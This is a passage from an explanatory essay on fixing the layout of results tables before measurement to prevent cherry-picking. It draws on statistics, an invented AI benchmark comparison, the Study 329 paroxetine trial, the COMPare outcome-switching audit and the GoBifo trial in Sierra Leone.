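# Fixing the Layout of a Results Table Before Measurement

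## How choosing rows after measurement distorts a results table

Fixing the layout of a results table in advance means publishing the table before taking any measurements, with its title, rows, columns and notes in place and its cells empty. The researchers then take their measurements and fill every cell, whether or not they like the numbers. The practice is a remedy for choosing rows after seeing all the results, which can make a table misleading even when its numbers are accurate.

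Each row of a results table holds one thing the researchers measured or compared, each column holds one kind of number about it, and a row and a column meet in a cell. In *Analyzing and Interpreting Data*, a chapter of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's field epidemiology manual, Dicker gives a blank table from an investigation of a 2013 outbreak of tularemia, a bacterial disease, in a Turkish village. Each row is a source of drinking water, and the attack rate is the share of a group who fell ill.

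| Water source | Ill | Well | Total | Attack rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap | | | | |
| Well | | | | |
| Spring | | | | |
| Bottle | | | | |
| Other | | | | |

Epidemiologists call a results table laid out before measurement a table shell or a dummy table. In one five-row example, 26.6% of the people who had drunk tap water fell ill, against 10.6% of those who had not. Dicker recommends shells to guide the analysis rather than to keep investigators honest, and wants investigators to decide what they will analyse before they write the questionnaire. But if investigators publish all five rows in advance, readers will also notice if the results include only the tap water row.

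Readers need a dated copy of the study plan to notice that researchers chose rows after measurement. Pre-registration provides one, because researchers file their plan in a public archive that timestamps it. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists three features of the practice: researchers specify the design and analysis beforehand, post the plan before they observe the outcomes, and report all the analyses they planned. Without the third, a researcher could register twelve outcomes and publish only four.

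Registration also lets a reader tell a study's confirmatory results from its exploratory ones. A confirmatory result answers a question that the researchers specified before they saw the data. An exploratory result comes from looking through the data and is a reason to run another study. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, argue that science needs both and that one study can contain both, but they worry about exploratory work presented as confirmatory. They surveyed 115 recent biostatistics articles that test statistical methods on simulated or real data, which makes them similar to AI benchmark papers. None of the articles labelled any of its research as either kind. They add that researchers who compare methods on real datasets sometimes drop a dataset or a method after seeing the results.

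### Fishing

Humphreys, Sanchez de la Sierra and van der Windt (2013) define this fault exactly in *Fishing, Commitment, and Communication*. They consider all the analyses a researcher could run in a given setting. Nobody knows their results before the research begins. An analysis is "fished" when the decision to report it depends on its result.

Their example is counting a flock of sheep, either by counting heads or by counting legs and dividing by four. A researcher who does both and then chooses to report the larger number has fished. Committing in advance to report the larger number is not fishing, although the result will still tend to be too high and readers may well dislike the method. Fishing is deliberately defined as a fault in reporting, whatever the quality of the analysis, and the definition covers unreported results as much as reported ones.

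Researchers can fish for results in good faith. Humphreys and colleagues describe a team that runs two tests of the same proposition and gets one positive and one negative result. The team infers that the positive test is probably the more sensitive instrument. That inference can be sound, but reporting only the positive test is a mistake. If the proposition is false and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of getting one positive and one negative is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, yet the published result is still presented as having a 5% false-alarm rate. An AI developer could easily do the same with two benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule) for the same kind of misbehaviour, dropping the one it considers "noisy" without saying so.

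Choosing rows after measurement doesn't undermine a claim that something exists or can happen. One black swan shows that black swans exist, however many failed searches go unreported. Similarly, a tester who gets a model to give dangerous instructions has shown that it can happen. But choosing rows this way can distort claims about how often it happens or which of two models is safer.

### Twelve rows and no real difference

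Fishing is easy to confuse with a neighbouring problem, that of multiple comparisons. A result counts as significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one that extreme no more than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. So when there is no effect, each outcome has a 95% chance of coming out unremarkable. If a study has *k* independent outcomes, all of them come out unremarkable with probability 0.95^*k*, and the chance of at least one significant result is

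1 − 0.95^*k*

For *k* = 12 that is 46%, and for *k* = 20 it is 64%. The figures are lower when outcomes rise and fall together. The US drug regulator, the FDA, uses weather as an analogy: if the chance of rain is 10% today and 10% tomorrow, the chance of rain on at least one of those days is nearly 20%.

These distortions occur even when the table includes every row. Humphreys and colleagues imagine an investigator who gathers 20 outcomes and declares a treatment effective if any one of them passes the 5% test. The rule is poor, but an investigator who states it and then follows it has not fished. They also imagine a researcher who fishes despite using sound statistics. This researcher has two families of 20 measures, corrects properly for multiple comparisons within each family, and then publishes only the family with the more interesting result.

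Olken (2015), in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, describes a "nefarious researcher" who can choose from 100 outcomes in an experiment that had no effect. On average, five of the outcomes will be significant at the 5% level, and the researcher reports only those five. About half of the five will favour the programme, so a researcher whose funder wants to hear that it works will still have enough results for a table.

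There are standard corrections for multiple comparisons. The simplest, the Bonferroni adjustment, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so in a study with three outcomes the threshold for each is 0.05/3, or roughly 0.017. Readers can apply it themselves if they know how many tests were run, but fishing hides that number. Someone looking at Olken's five published outcomes would divide by five instead of 100.

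Suppose two AI models, A and B, are equally safe, and a developer tests both on 12 independent safety benchmarks. Each benchmark measures the percentage of test items that a model handled safely. Because the samples are finite, each measured difference between the models has a standard error of 2 points, meaning it typically differs from the true difference of zero by about that much. The developer of model A publishes only the four rows most favourable to A. All the figures below are invented.

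| Benchmark | Model A (%) | Model B (%) | Full table: A − B | Selected table: A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack requests | 91.0 | 92.0 | −1.0 | left out |
| Deception | 84.6 | 81.4 | +3.2 | +3.2 |
| Extremist content | 93.1 | 92.5 | +0.6 | left out |
| Fraud | 89.2 | 91.4 | −2.2 | left out |
| Harassment | 90.7 | 89.1 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| Jailbreaks | 76.3 | 79.5 | −3.2 | left out |
| Medical misinformation | 87.9 | 88.1 | −0.2 | left out |
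| Privacy | 85.8 | 83.6 | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Prompt injection | 72.4 | 74.0 | −1.6 | left out |
| Self-harm | 94.3 | 94.1 | +0.2 | left out |
| Sycophancy | 80.5 | 79.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Weapons requests | 95.2 | 95.8 | −0.6 | left out |
| **Average difference** | | | **0.0** | **+2.0** |

The models tie in the full table, but in the selected one model A leads on every row, by an average of 2 points. A lead of this size is typical when the rows are chosen this way. The largest four of 12 random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, average about 1.02. With a standard error of 2 points, the expected false lead is therefore 2.04 points.

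The selected table looks even stronger to a reader who knows some statistics, because its average lead is significant although no single row is. The largest difference, 3.2 points, is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, below the usual threshold of 1.96. But the average of four independent rows has a standard error of 2/√4, or 1 point, so a lead of 2.0 points just passes the threshold. Roughly half of all such selections would pass it, even with no real difference between the two models. The developer of model B could print the jailbreak, fraud, prompt injection and cyberattack rows and report a 2-point lead for model B, much as economists once drew two opposite tables from one dataset in Sierra Leone.

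Quadrupling the number of test items would halve the standard error and shrink the expected false lead to about 1 point, but a false lead would still pass the significance test exactly as often.

Choosing rows after measurement can mislead readers even when the results contain no noise. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ran 13 forecasting methods on a pool of standard datasets and counted how many an author could present as the best by choosing which datasets to report. With four datasets, which they describe as the usual number, six of the 13 could come first and ten could make the top three. With six datasets, ten could still make the top three. Some methods, such as the neural network Informer, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. Some of that spread must reflect real strengths and weaknesses, which would remain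 even with more data. An author who reports only the strengths still misleads readers about the method as a whole.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), a paper on a large public collection of such datasets, goes further by presenting a deliberately worthless idea that looks very good when reported on 20 hand-picked datasets. It also makes probably the most important point for anyone reading a finished table, which is that an outsider finds it "essentially impossible to know" whether the researchers chose a subset before or after they had results. A table of four rows can be identical in both cases.

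Developers who publish AI results have ample opportunity to choose rows after measurement. According to *GardenBench* (2026), they often leave out weaker results when they publish their own evaluations. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) gathered developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks and found scores for only 10.3% of the possible pairings. Most of the gaps may well be tests that nobody ran, since nobody runs every benchmark on every model. But readers can't distinguish those gaps from results withheld because they were disappointing, and Lin and Lin warn that the unreported scores may follow a different distribution from the reported ones.

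### What a blank table fixes and what it leaves open

Registration alone does not guarantee that a study reports what it planned. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, examined 2,006 sports science articles and found that 201 were preregistered. Of the 134 preregistered articles that stated a hypothesis, 93 had registered a different hypothesis or none. In economics, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading journals. Registered and unregistered studies showed similar levels of p-hacking, the habit of adjusting an analysis until it yields significance, but registered studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less. Careful researchers may be more likely to write complete plans, so the comparison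 does not prove that the plans reduced p-hacking. It does suggest that a detailed plan matters more than registration itself, and a blank results table is a compact way to provide that detail.

Fixing the layout before measurement makes missing rows visible. If the developer of model A had published 12 benchmark names beforehand, readers could see that a table with only four of them was missing eight. Fixing the columns commits the developer to comparing particular versions of particular models. This matters because a developer can test several variants in private and enter the best, which inflates the published margin. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) shows that the amount of inflation depends on facts outsiders cannot see. Fixing the row order keeps the developer from moving an unfavorable result to the bottom. Fixing the units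 keeps the developer from choosing whichever description of a change sounds more impressive, such as calling a fall in unsafe answers from 2% to 1% a halving rather than a drop of one percentage point.

Researchers can also choose a headline row in advance, the one that will decide the study's main conclusion. Olken gives the example of an after-school tutoring programme whose evaluators choose test scores as their primary outcome. Test scores do not change, but the dropout rate improves. Under a fixed plan, policymakers should put much less weight on the dropout result than if the evaluators had chosen it as the primary outcome. This may seem harsh, since the result might be true, but the evaluators can still report it as exploratory.

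The table also needs a rule for missing scores, because benchmarks break, models time out, and access to a rival's system can lapse halfway through. If the notes to the blank table require a reason in place of each missing score, readers can see which runs failed, and a developer would have to lie to hide an unwelcome score by leaving it out.

The notes have to define each row precisely enough for someone else to fill it. Olken's rule of thumb is that two programmers, given the plan separately, should produce the same outcome variable without asking any questions. Few row labels meet that standard on their own. Because a single row can involve many unstated choices, a team working in Congo filled its tables with scrambled data beforehand.

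Fully specifying a blank table in advance does not solve the multiple-comparisons problem. If two equally good models are compared on 12 fixed rows, there is still a 46% chance that at least one row will show a significant difference. But readers know there were 12 comparisons and can correct for them.

Fixing the rows before measurement doesn't ensure that they are worth reporting. A developer could commit in advance to a dozen benchmarks that every current model passes, fill in every cell, and publish a table that involves no cherry-picking but contains almost no information. Whether the benchmarks measure anything that matters for safety is a separate question, but people can at least debate it more calmly before the scores arrive.

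Fixing the rows also leaves open how to interpret the table as a whole. If each of 12 rows can favour model A, favour model B or be undecided, there are 3^12, or 531,441, possible patterns, which is too many to interpret in advance. Humphreys and colleagues calculated more than 14 million patterns for 15 hypotheses, and concluded that researchers can register how they will read a single row but should treat any account of the overall pattern as theorising after the fact. A developer whose model wins on deception and loses on jailbreaks can still argue afterwards that deception matters more, but because the blank table included a jailbreak row, readers will see that result too.

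## Clinical trials: blank tables in the plan and outcomes changed after it

Drug trials have had international rules for fixing an analysis in advance since the 1990s, and several audits have checked how well trialists follow them. Trialists usually assign patients at random to a drug or a placebo. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the staff who treat and assess them know who is taking which. Blinding protects the results table as well as the measurements, because nobody can pick the rows that favour the drug without knowing which patients took it.

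### From the protocol to the filled table

A trial's protocol sets out the design and the main features of the analysis, and an ethics committee has to approve it before patients join. The main international guidance on trial statistics is E9, which regulators and industry bodies from the European Union, Japan and the United States wrote together. The FDA published it in the United States as *International Conference on Harmonisation; Guidance on Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials; Availability* (1998). Under E9, a protocol should normally name a single primary outcome and define it exactly. "Mortality", for instance, is too vague because it could mean the share of patients alive on a set date or the whole pattern of survival. The trial statistician and the other responsible staff approve the protocol and any amendments.

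The statisticians then write the analysis plan, which describes the calculations in much more detail. They can finish it after the protocol, but under E9 they should finish it before unblinding and keep a formal record of when each happened. In *Guidelines for the Content of Statistical Analysis Plans in Clinical Trials*, Gamble, Krishan and colleagues (2017) recommend that the plan's author, the senior statistician and the chief investigator sign it. According to *Statistical Analysis Plan*, a EUPATI training page on drug development, the sponsor sends the plan to regulators and attaches it to the final study report, and auditors use it to check that the analysis followed the plan.

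When the last patient has finished, the statisticians carry out a blind review, in which they look over the data without the treatment codes and decide what to do about outliers, missing values and patients who broke the trial's rules. Gamble and colleagues treat this as the last chance to amend the plan. The statisticians should label any later change as a deviation in every publication.

The next step is the database lock, after which nobody may alter the data. *Statistical Considerations* (2026), a procedure from Warwick Clinical Trials Unit, a British university unit, describes the steps leading up to it. The statistician takes a frozen copy of the database, checks it for impossible or missing values, and sends queries to the trial team. The team corrects the live database and the statistician freezes it again. Nobody should unblind the trial by attaching the treatment codes until after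 the lock. The order matters because a team that could still correct records after unblinding might look harder for errors in the group that did badly.

The statistician can now fill in the table. At Warwick, a second statistician reviews the code that derives the primary outcome from the raw data, and the trial statistician records on a form whether the analysis followed the plan.

### Blank tables are a custom

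Neither E9 nor the 2017 guidance requires a blank table. E9 comes closest, because the FDA text advises settling the details of "presentation and tabulation" at about the time of the blind review, so that the tables are fully planned before the analysis starts. A sponsor could do that in a few paragraphs of prose, and E9 is guidance that does not bind the agency or the public.

Gamble and colleagues asked 39 funders and regulators what a plan should contain, and 21 of the 28 that replied had no guidance. They then polled statisticians, journal editors, regulators and people from industry on 110 candidate items, which they reduced to a minimum list of 55 by holding a consensus meeting and merging items. The list covers the definition and units of each outcome, how to present treatment effects, and how to code and summarise adverse events, which are any harmful or unwelcome changes in a patient's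 health during the trial, but it does not include a blank table. British trialists still work to both documents, since the UK guidance page *Statistical Data Analysis* recommends them and adds that the country's amended trial regulations contain no new statutory requirements on statistics.

Blank tables are therefore a custom, dating from at least 2003. The one-page *Checklist for dummy tables*, published that year, recommends drawing them before the data collection forms are final and appending them to the protocol. The set should include the flow of patients through the trial, their characteristics at the start, the outcomes with effect sizes and 95% confidence intervals, any subgroup analyses, and the adverse events.

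That timing is much stricter than E9's and probably better. A team that draws its tables during the blind review can see the totals but not which group had which results. If 17 patients out of 275 have become suicidal, the team already knows that a row for suicidal behaviour could be awkward. Drawing the tables early also reveals any row that the forms don't collect data for, while the forms can still be fixed. Economists also draw blank tables in advance, and a team in Oregon published its plan with the effect columns left blank.

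Statisticians can now make these tables with software. The cards package, documented in *Mock ARDs* (2025), produces empty tables with "xx" where a whole number will go and "xx.x" for a number with one decimal place. The table below is an invented example that uses the same placeholders.

| Adverse event | Drug (N = xx) | Placebo (N = xx) |
|---|---|---|
| Any adverse event | xx (xx.x%) | xx (xx.x%) |
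| Any serious adverse event | xx (xx.x%) | xx (xx.x%) |
| Stopped treatment because of an adverse event | xx (xx.x%) | xx (xx.x%) |
| Psychiatric disorders: any | xx (xx.x%) | xx (xx.x%) |
| Psychiatric disorders: suicidal ideation | xx (xx.x%) | xx (xx.x%) |
| [Every other psychiatric term recorded] | xx (xx.x%) | xx (xx.x%) |
| [Every other body system, with its terms] | xx (xx.x%) | xx (xx.x%) |

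*Notes: N is the number of patients who took at least one dose. Count each patient once per row. Code all terms with MedDRA. Print every term recorded, with no minimum frequency.*

In each cell, the first placeholder is the number of patients who had the event and the second is that number as a percentage of N. "xx" doesn't limit the count to two digits. The rows in square brackets are also placeholders, because nobody can name every side effect of a new drug in advance, so the notes set a rule for generating them. The row labels are terms from MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary that maps a doctor's own words, such as "wants to die", to an agreed term.

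### Study 329: the rows for benefit

Study 329 is a well-documented case of a published table that departed from the trial's protocol. Starting in 1994, SmithKline Beecham (now GlaxoSmithKline) tested its antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil) in 275 adolescents with major depression. For eight weeks, one group took paroxetine, another took the older antidepressant imipramine, and a third took a placebo. Martin Keller and colleagues concluded in a 2001 paper that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" in adolescents.

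Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, reanalysed the trial from the company's data, following the original protocol. It named two primary outcomes. One was the change in score on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression that a clinician fills in. The other was the share of patients who responded, meaning that their Hamilton score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below. The secondary outcomes included five further scales. The reanalysis gave these results after eight weeks, using each patient's last available score:

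| Outcome in the protocol | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary: change in Hamilton score | −10.7 | −9.0 | −9.1 | 0.20 |
| Primary: patients who responded (%) | 66.7 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 0.27 |
| Change in depression items of the K-SADS-L interview | −11.4 | −9.5 | −9.4 | 0.13 |
| Clinical global impression (lower is better) | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.16 |
| Change in autonomous functioning | 14.7 | 11.6 | 9.3 | 0.39 |
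| Change in self-perception | 13.2 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.88 |
| Change in impact of sickness | −11.4 | −13.0 | −9.9 | 0.23 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. All seven rows slightly favour paroxetine over placebo, but they measure overlapping things in the same patients, so they are far from independent. On the Hamilton scale, the difference between paroxetine and placebo was 1.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.7 to 3.9 points, calculated from the standard errors. A small benefit is still possible, but the interval narrowly excludes the 4 points that the protocol had set as a clinically meaningful difference.

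The company's internal report tested 28 outcomes, and the 2001 paper listed eight. Four of the eight weren't in the protocol, and those four were the only significant ones:

- remission, meaning a final Hamilton score of 8 or below
- the single item about depressed mood on the Hamilton scale
- the single item about depressed mood in the K-SADS-L interview
- a global impression of "much improved" or "very much improved"

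All four new outcomes came from scales that the protocol included. Remission used one of the protocol's two alternative criteria for response and dropped the other, a 50% fall in score. A blank table with a row labelled "Hamilton scale" would have fitted the planned outcomes and two of the new ones, so it would have protected readers only if its notes had included exact scoring rules for each row. If the treatment had no effect, testing 28 outcomes at the 5% level would still produce 1.4 false positives on average, and when outcomes overlap this much, false positives tend to occur together.

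The 2015 team found that its efficacy figures matched those in the company's report. The disagreement about whether the drug worked came from the choice of outcomes and tests. The protocol called for an overall test across all three groups, with pairwise comparisons only if that test was significant. The paper reported only the pairwise comparisons.

In its report, the company defended the four outcomes by saying they belonged to an analysis plan written about two months before unblinding. If so, nobody chose them by looking at the results. But the report doesn't include the plan, and Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GlaxoSmithKline for it without success. A dated public copy would have shown whether the outcomes were chosen before unblinding. Even if they were, they would not count as confirmatory under E9, which reserves that word for analyses in the protocol or its amendments.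 The company amended the protocol twice for other reasons but never added these outcomes.

Le Noury and colleagues declared competing interests in their reanalysis. One of them had been an expert witness for people suing over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another to analyse company documents for a class action over this trial. However, they submitted their analysis plan to GlaxoSmithKline, which approved it in December 2013, and they released their data. GlaxoSmithKline has maintained that the 2001 paper reflected its authors' honest views and was not misleading.

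### Study 329: the rows for harm

The paper's safety results went wrong by another route. The protocol didn't specify a coding dictionary for adverse events, so the company used its own, in which most suicidal thoughts and acts came under the term "emotional lability". Le Noury and colleagues recoded the events with MedDRA, without knowing which drug each patient had taken. They counted the patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour as follows:

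| Source of the count | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 paper | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

Part of the increase comes from including the weeks when patients were coming off the drugs, and part comes from judgements about how to code cases. The team rated two of its 17 cases as only possible and named three whose coding others might dispute. But even if every count had been right, the paper's row label would have hidden the problem, since few doctors reading "emotional lability" would have thought of suicide.

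Combining rows also made the difference between paroxetine and placebo look smaller. The 2001 paper put psychiatric events under "nervous system" along with headaches and dizziness, which are common on placebo too. That gave 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, a ratio of less than two to one. Without the headaches and dizziness, there were 61 events on paroxetine and 15 on placebo, a ratio of about four to one.

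The paper also left out any adverse event that affected fewer than 5% of patients. In a group of 93, this excluded an event that affected four patients, even if nobody on placebo had it. The cut-off, the coding and incomplete records led to different totals for adverse events on paroxetine: 265 in the paper, 338 in the company's report and 481 in the reanalysis. The reanalysts then read the original case forms of about a third of the patients and found another 23 events that had never reached the database.

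A trialist who swaps in a more flattering benefit outcome may persuade doctors to prescribe a drug that doesn't work. Naming one primary outcome in advance and correcting for the number of tests are both good defences against this. Neither helps much when a trialist leaves out a harm, which hides a danger, possibly from patients for whom the drug does work. The harm may be one that nobody thought to include in the table, and correcting for multiple tests makes a real harm even harder to detect.

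The FDA text of E9 treats safety differently. For side effects, missing a real one is usually a bigger worry than raising a false alarm. Sponsors should report all adverse events, whether or not anyone blames the drug, and should explain in the protocol any rule for ignoring mild ones. E9 mostly favours plain counts and confidence intervals over significance tests. Trials are too small for significance to be a fair filter for harms. If a drug harms one patient in 100, a group of 93 has a 39% chance of containing no case. In Study 329, the protocol called for descriptive comparisons, but Keller and colleagues set aside unfavourable safety results because the differences weren't significant.

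Study 329 is not the only such case. Le Noury and colleagues cite an examination of 142 studies of six psychiatric drugs, where each study had both a journal article and a trial summary. The articles left out 94 of the 151 deaths and eight of the 15 suicides recorded in the summaries.

The 2001 paper has been very hard to correct. New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for consumer fraud over its paroxetine trial data in 2004, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*. The journal did not attach an expression of concern to the paper until 2025, shortly after a lawyer, George Murgatroyd, sued to force a retraction. An editor at the BMJ called the notice "devoid of detail" in Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge has since dismissed the suit, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge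 tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). Demasi's *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329* reports that Murgatroyd has now filed another suit, asking for a corrective notice that buyers would see before paying for the paper.

### The COMPare audit

Study 329 predates compulsory registration, and it could have been an unusually bad case. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) assessed outcome reporting in leading journals two decades later. They checked all 67 trials that five of these journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that requires authors to report every planned outcome and to declare and explain any change.

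For each trial, the auditors looked for a protocol dated before the trial began. If they couldn't find one, they used the last registry entry from before that date. One researcher matched the planned outcomes to the published ones, a second checked the work, and a senior colleague repeated it. If a paper declared a change, the auditors counted the outcome as correctly reported, so they penalised only undeclared changes. They then wrote to the journal about every trial with a discrepancy and put all their coding online.

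They sent letters about 58 of the 67 trials, or 87%. The plans contained 97 primary outcomes, of which 76% appeared correctly in the papers, and 818 secondary outcomes, of which only 55% appeared at all. Altogether, 386 planned outcomes were missing and 365 new ones had slipped in without any declaration, an average of 5.4 per trial. (An earlier tally from the same project, 354 missing and 357 added, still circulates, for instance in *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*.)

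| Journal | Trials | Planned outcomes missing | Outcomes silently added | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 36 | 32 | 5 | 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 13 | 25 | 2 | 2 |
| JAMA | 13 | 37 | 53 | 11 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 86 | 192 | 20 | 16 |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 214 | 63 | 20 | 0 |
| **Total** | **67** | **386** | **365** | **58** | **23** |

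Trials in the New England Journal account for more than half of the missing outcomes, largely because they planned so many secondary outcomes, about 18 each. All 28 of their planned primary outcomes appeared somewhere in the papers.

The journals' replies were mostly unapologetic. The New England Journal said that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that it lacked the space to print every secondary outcome. The space argument is weak, because the same papers included many unplanned outcomes. The journal also said that interested readers could compare the paper with the protocol, which took the auditors between one and seven hours per trial. JAMA said that it would not ordinarily consider letters that only pointed out unpublished secondary outcomes, and that errors in a registry were more a matter for its managers. The Lancet published most of the letters but left the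 trialists to answer them. The BMJ posted both letters it received online and formally corrected one trial report.

The most serious argument came from the editors of Annals, who wrote that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". They argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones and that registry entries are often vague or out of date. The first point isn't an objection to the audit, which accepted any declared change. The second has some merit. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the start, so the auditors had to judge the other 38 by their registry entries. For one Annals trial, they found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period in two registries and a protocol. But if a trial's only public plan is too vague to check, readers can't know whether the researchers chose the rows after seeing the results.

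Goldacre and colleagues counted discrepancies without assessing whether they made the treatment look better, and they counted a missing quality-of-life score the same as a missing measure of harm. Their audit therefore doesn't show how many of these papers misled readers about benefit or safety. For evidence on which results the changes favour, they cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier audits. In the median audit, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. In the eight audits that looked at statistical significance, the switching favoured significant results in half of the trials. The reviewers thought this was an underestimate because they often couldn't see the omitted results.

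The auditors, incidentally, added two outcomes of their own after writing their protocol, and declared both.

### Before and after registration

A registry can expose a switched outcome only if trialists use it properly. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu and colleagues, 2009) examined 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology from 2008, a few years after leading journals had made registration a condition of publication. It counted a trial as adequately registered if the trialists had registered it before it ended and stated the primary outcome clearly. Only 147 trials (46%) passed this test, which is generous because it lets trialists register when most of the data are already in. Of the rest, 89 had no registration, 45 were registered after they ended, 39 had no clear primary outcome, and three had both of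 the last two faults.

Of the 147 adequately registered trials, 46 published a primary outcome that differed from the registered one. Mathieu and colleagues could assess the effect of the change in 23 of the 46, and in 19 it favoured a significant result. A reader could therefore have confirmed that the published primary outcome matched the registered one in 101 of the original 323 trials, less than a third.

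Kaplan and Irvin (2015) provide striking evidence that registration changes results. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, they examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for preventing or treating heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They divided the trials at 2000, when the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials (8%).

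Chance is a poor explanation for a drop of that size. Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether later trials were more likely to compare the treatment with another active drug, which would make success harder, and whether industry co-funding had changed the results. Neither explained the drop, but registration was strongly associated with it. There is an obvious mechanism, since before 2000 investigators who had measured a dozen outcomes could decide afterwards which was the main one.

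But registration became common over the same decades as other changes. Heart patients in later trials were already receiving better routine care, including drugs that earlier trials had shown to work, so a new treatment had less left to improve. Researchers may also have found the easy successes first. Another reason for caution is that registration alone went with little or no drop in p-hacking in the economics trials that Brodeur, Cook and colleagues compared. Registration may well have caused part of the fall in the heart trials, but a comparison of 30 older trials with 25 newer ones can't show how much.

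## Sierra Leone: two opposite tables from one dataset

Audits such as COMPare show that researchers change their rows, but they seldom show what a paper could have claimed with different rows. *Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2012) shows this for a trial of GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio), a World Bank-funded government programme in Sierra Leone. The three economists followed a fixed plan and then published two misleading tables that they could have printed instead.

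Sierra Leone emerged from civil war in 2002 with few public services. Its local chiefs held power for life, and women and young men had little say. The GoBifo programme gave each village $4,667, about $100 per household, for projects such as latrines, school repairs, carpentry training or seed. Each village set up a development committee, with leading roles for women and people under 35, and one of the three signatories on the village bank account had to be a woman. Facilitators spent about a day a week in each village, or roughly six months in total between 2006 and 2009. The programme was meant to leave behind new buildings and a more democratic way of running the village.

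A computer selected 236 villages in two districts and assigned half to GoBifo, leaving 118 as controls. The researchers surveyed 12 households per village in 2005 and again in 2009. As the programme ended, they set every village three practical tests. They handed out building-material vouchers that villagers could use only if they raised matching money. They let each village choose between a carton of batteries and some bags of salt, and noted who spoke. Finally, they gave each village a large tarpaulin and came back unannounced five months later to see what had happened to it.

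### The plan and its results

The team reported 334 outcomes. Since there is no standard measure of a village's institutions, a researcher could present almost any handful of these outcomes as the important ones. In October 2005, before the baseline survey, the researchers and the GoBifo staff agreed on a list of hypotheses so that nobody could later claim that the programme had had other aims. The staff were interested in "social capital", which the researchers considered too vague to rule that out.

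In August 2009 the researchers archived a full plan that assigned the outcomes to hypotheses, and in March 2010 they added a supplement for the return visit. They filed the main plan during data entry, before any analysis, but they advise others to file before collecting the follow-up data.

The hypotheses became the rows of the main results table. Each effect below is an average over the outcomes in its row, measured in standard deviations, so an effect of 1 would equal the typical spread among control villages. The p values are adjusted for testing 12 hypotheses.

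| Hypothesis | Outcomes | Effect | Standard error | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Project implementation | 7 | 0.703 | 0.055 | <0.001 |
| 2. Local public services | 18 | 0.204 | 0.039 | <0.001 |
| 3. Economic welfare | 15 | 0.376 | 0.047 | <0.001 |
| 4. Collective action | 15 | 0.012 | 0.037 | 0.980 |
| 5. Inclusion of vulnerable groups | 47 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.980 |
| 6. Local authority | 25 | 0.056 | 0.037 | 0.664 |
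| 7. Trust | 12 | 0.042 | 0.046 | 0.913 |
| 8. Community groups | 15 | 0.028 | 0.037 | 0.913 |
| 9. Information about governance | 17 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.913 |
| 10. Participation in governance | 18 | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.315 |
| 11. Crime and conflict | 8 | 0.010 | 0.043 | 0.980 |
| 12. Political and social attitudes | 9 | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.913 |

*Some outcomes count under more than one hypothesis. The table leaves out outcomes that apply only to some villages, such as the quality of a school.*

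GoBifo clearly improved the outcomes in the first three rows. It raised the share of villages with a working latrine by 21 percentage points, from 46% in control villages, and the share with a bank account by 71 points, from 8%. It hardly affected the outcomes in the other nine rows, which cover institutions. The combined effect on those rows was 0.028, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.012 to 0.068. In the voucher test, 62 GoBifo villages and 64 control villages raised the money. At the meetings about salt and batteries, around 25 women attended and two spoke, in both GoBifo and control villages.

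If participation in governance had been the only hypothesis tested, the gain would have been significant (p = 0.045). But much of that gain came from village committees and plans, which GoBifo itself had set up.

### Two stories from 13 rows

Casey and colleagues then deliberately ignored their plan and picked rows to suit each of two conclusions. These six support the claim that GoBifo weakened village institutions:

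| Outcome | Control villages (%) | Effect of GoBifo (points) | Standard error | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended the meeting about the tarpaulin | 81 | −4 | 2 | 5 |
| Everybody had an equal say in how to use it | 51 | −11 | 6 | 5 |
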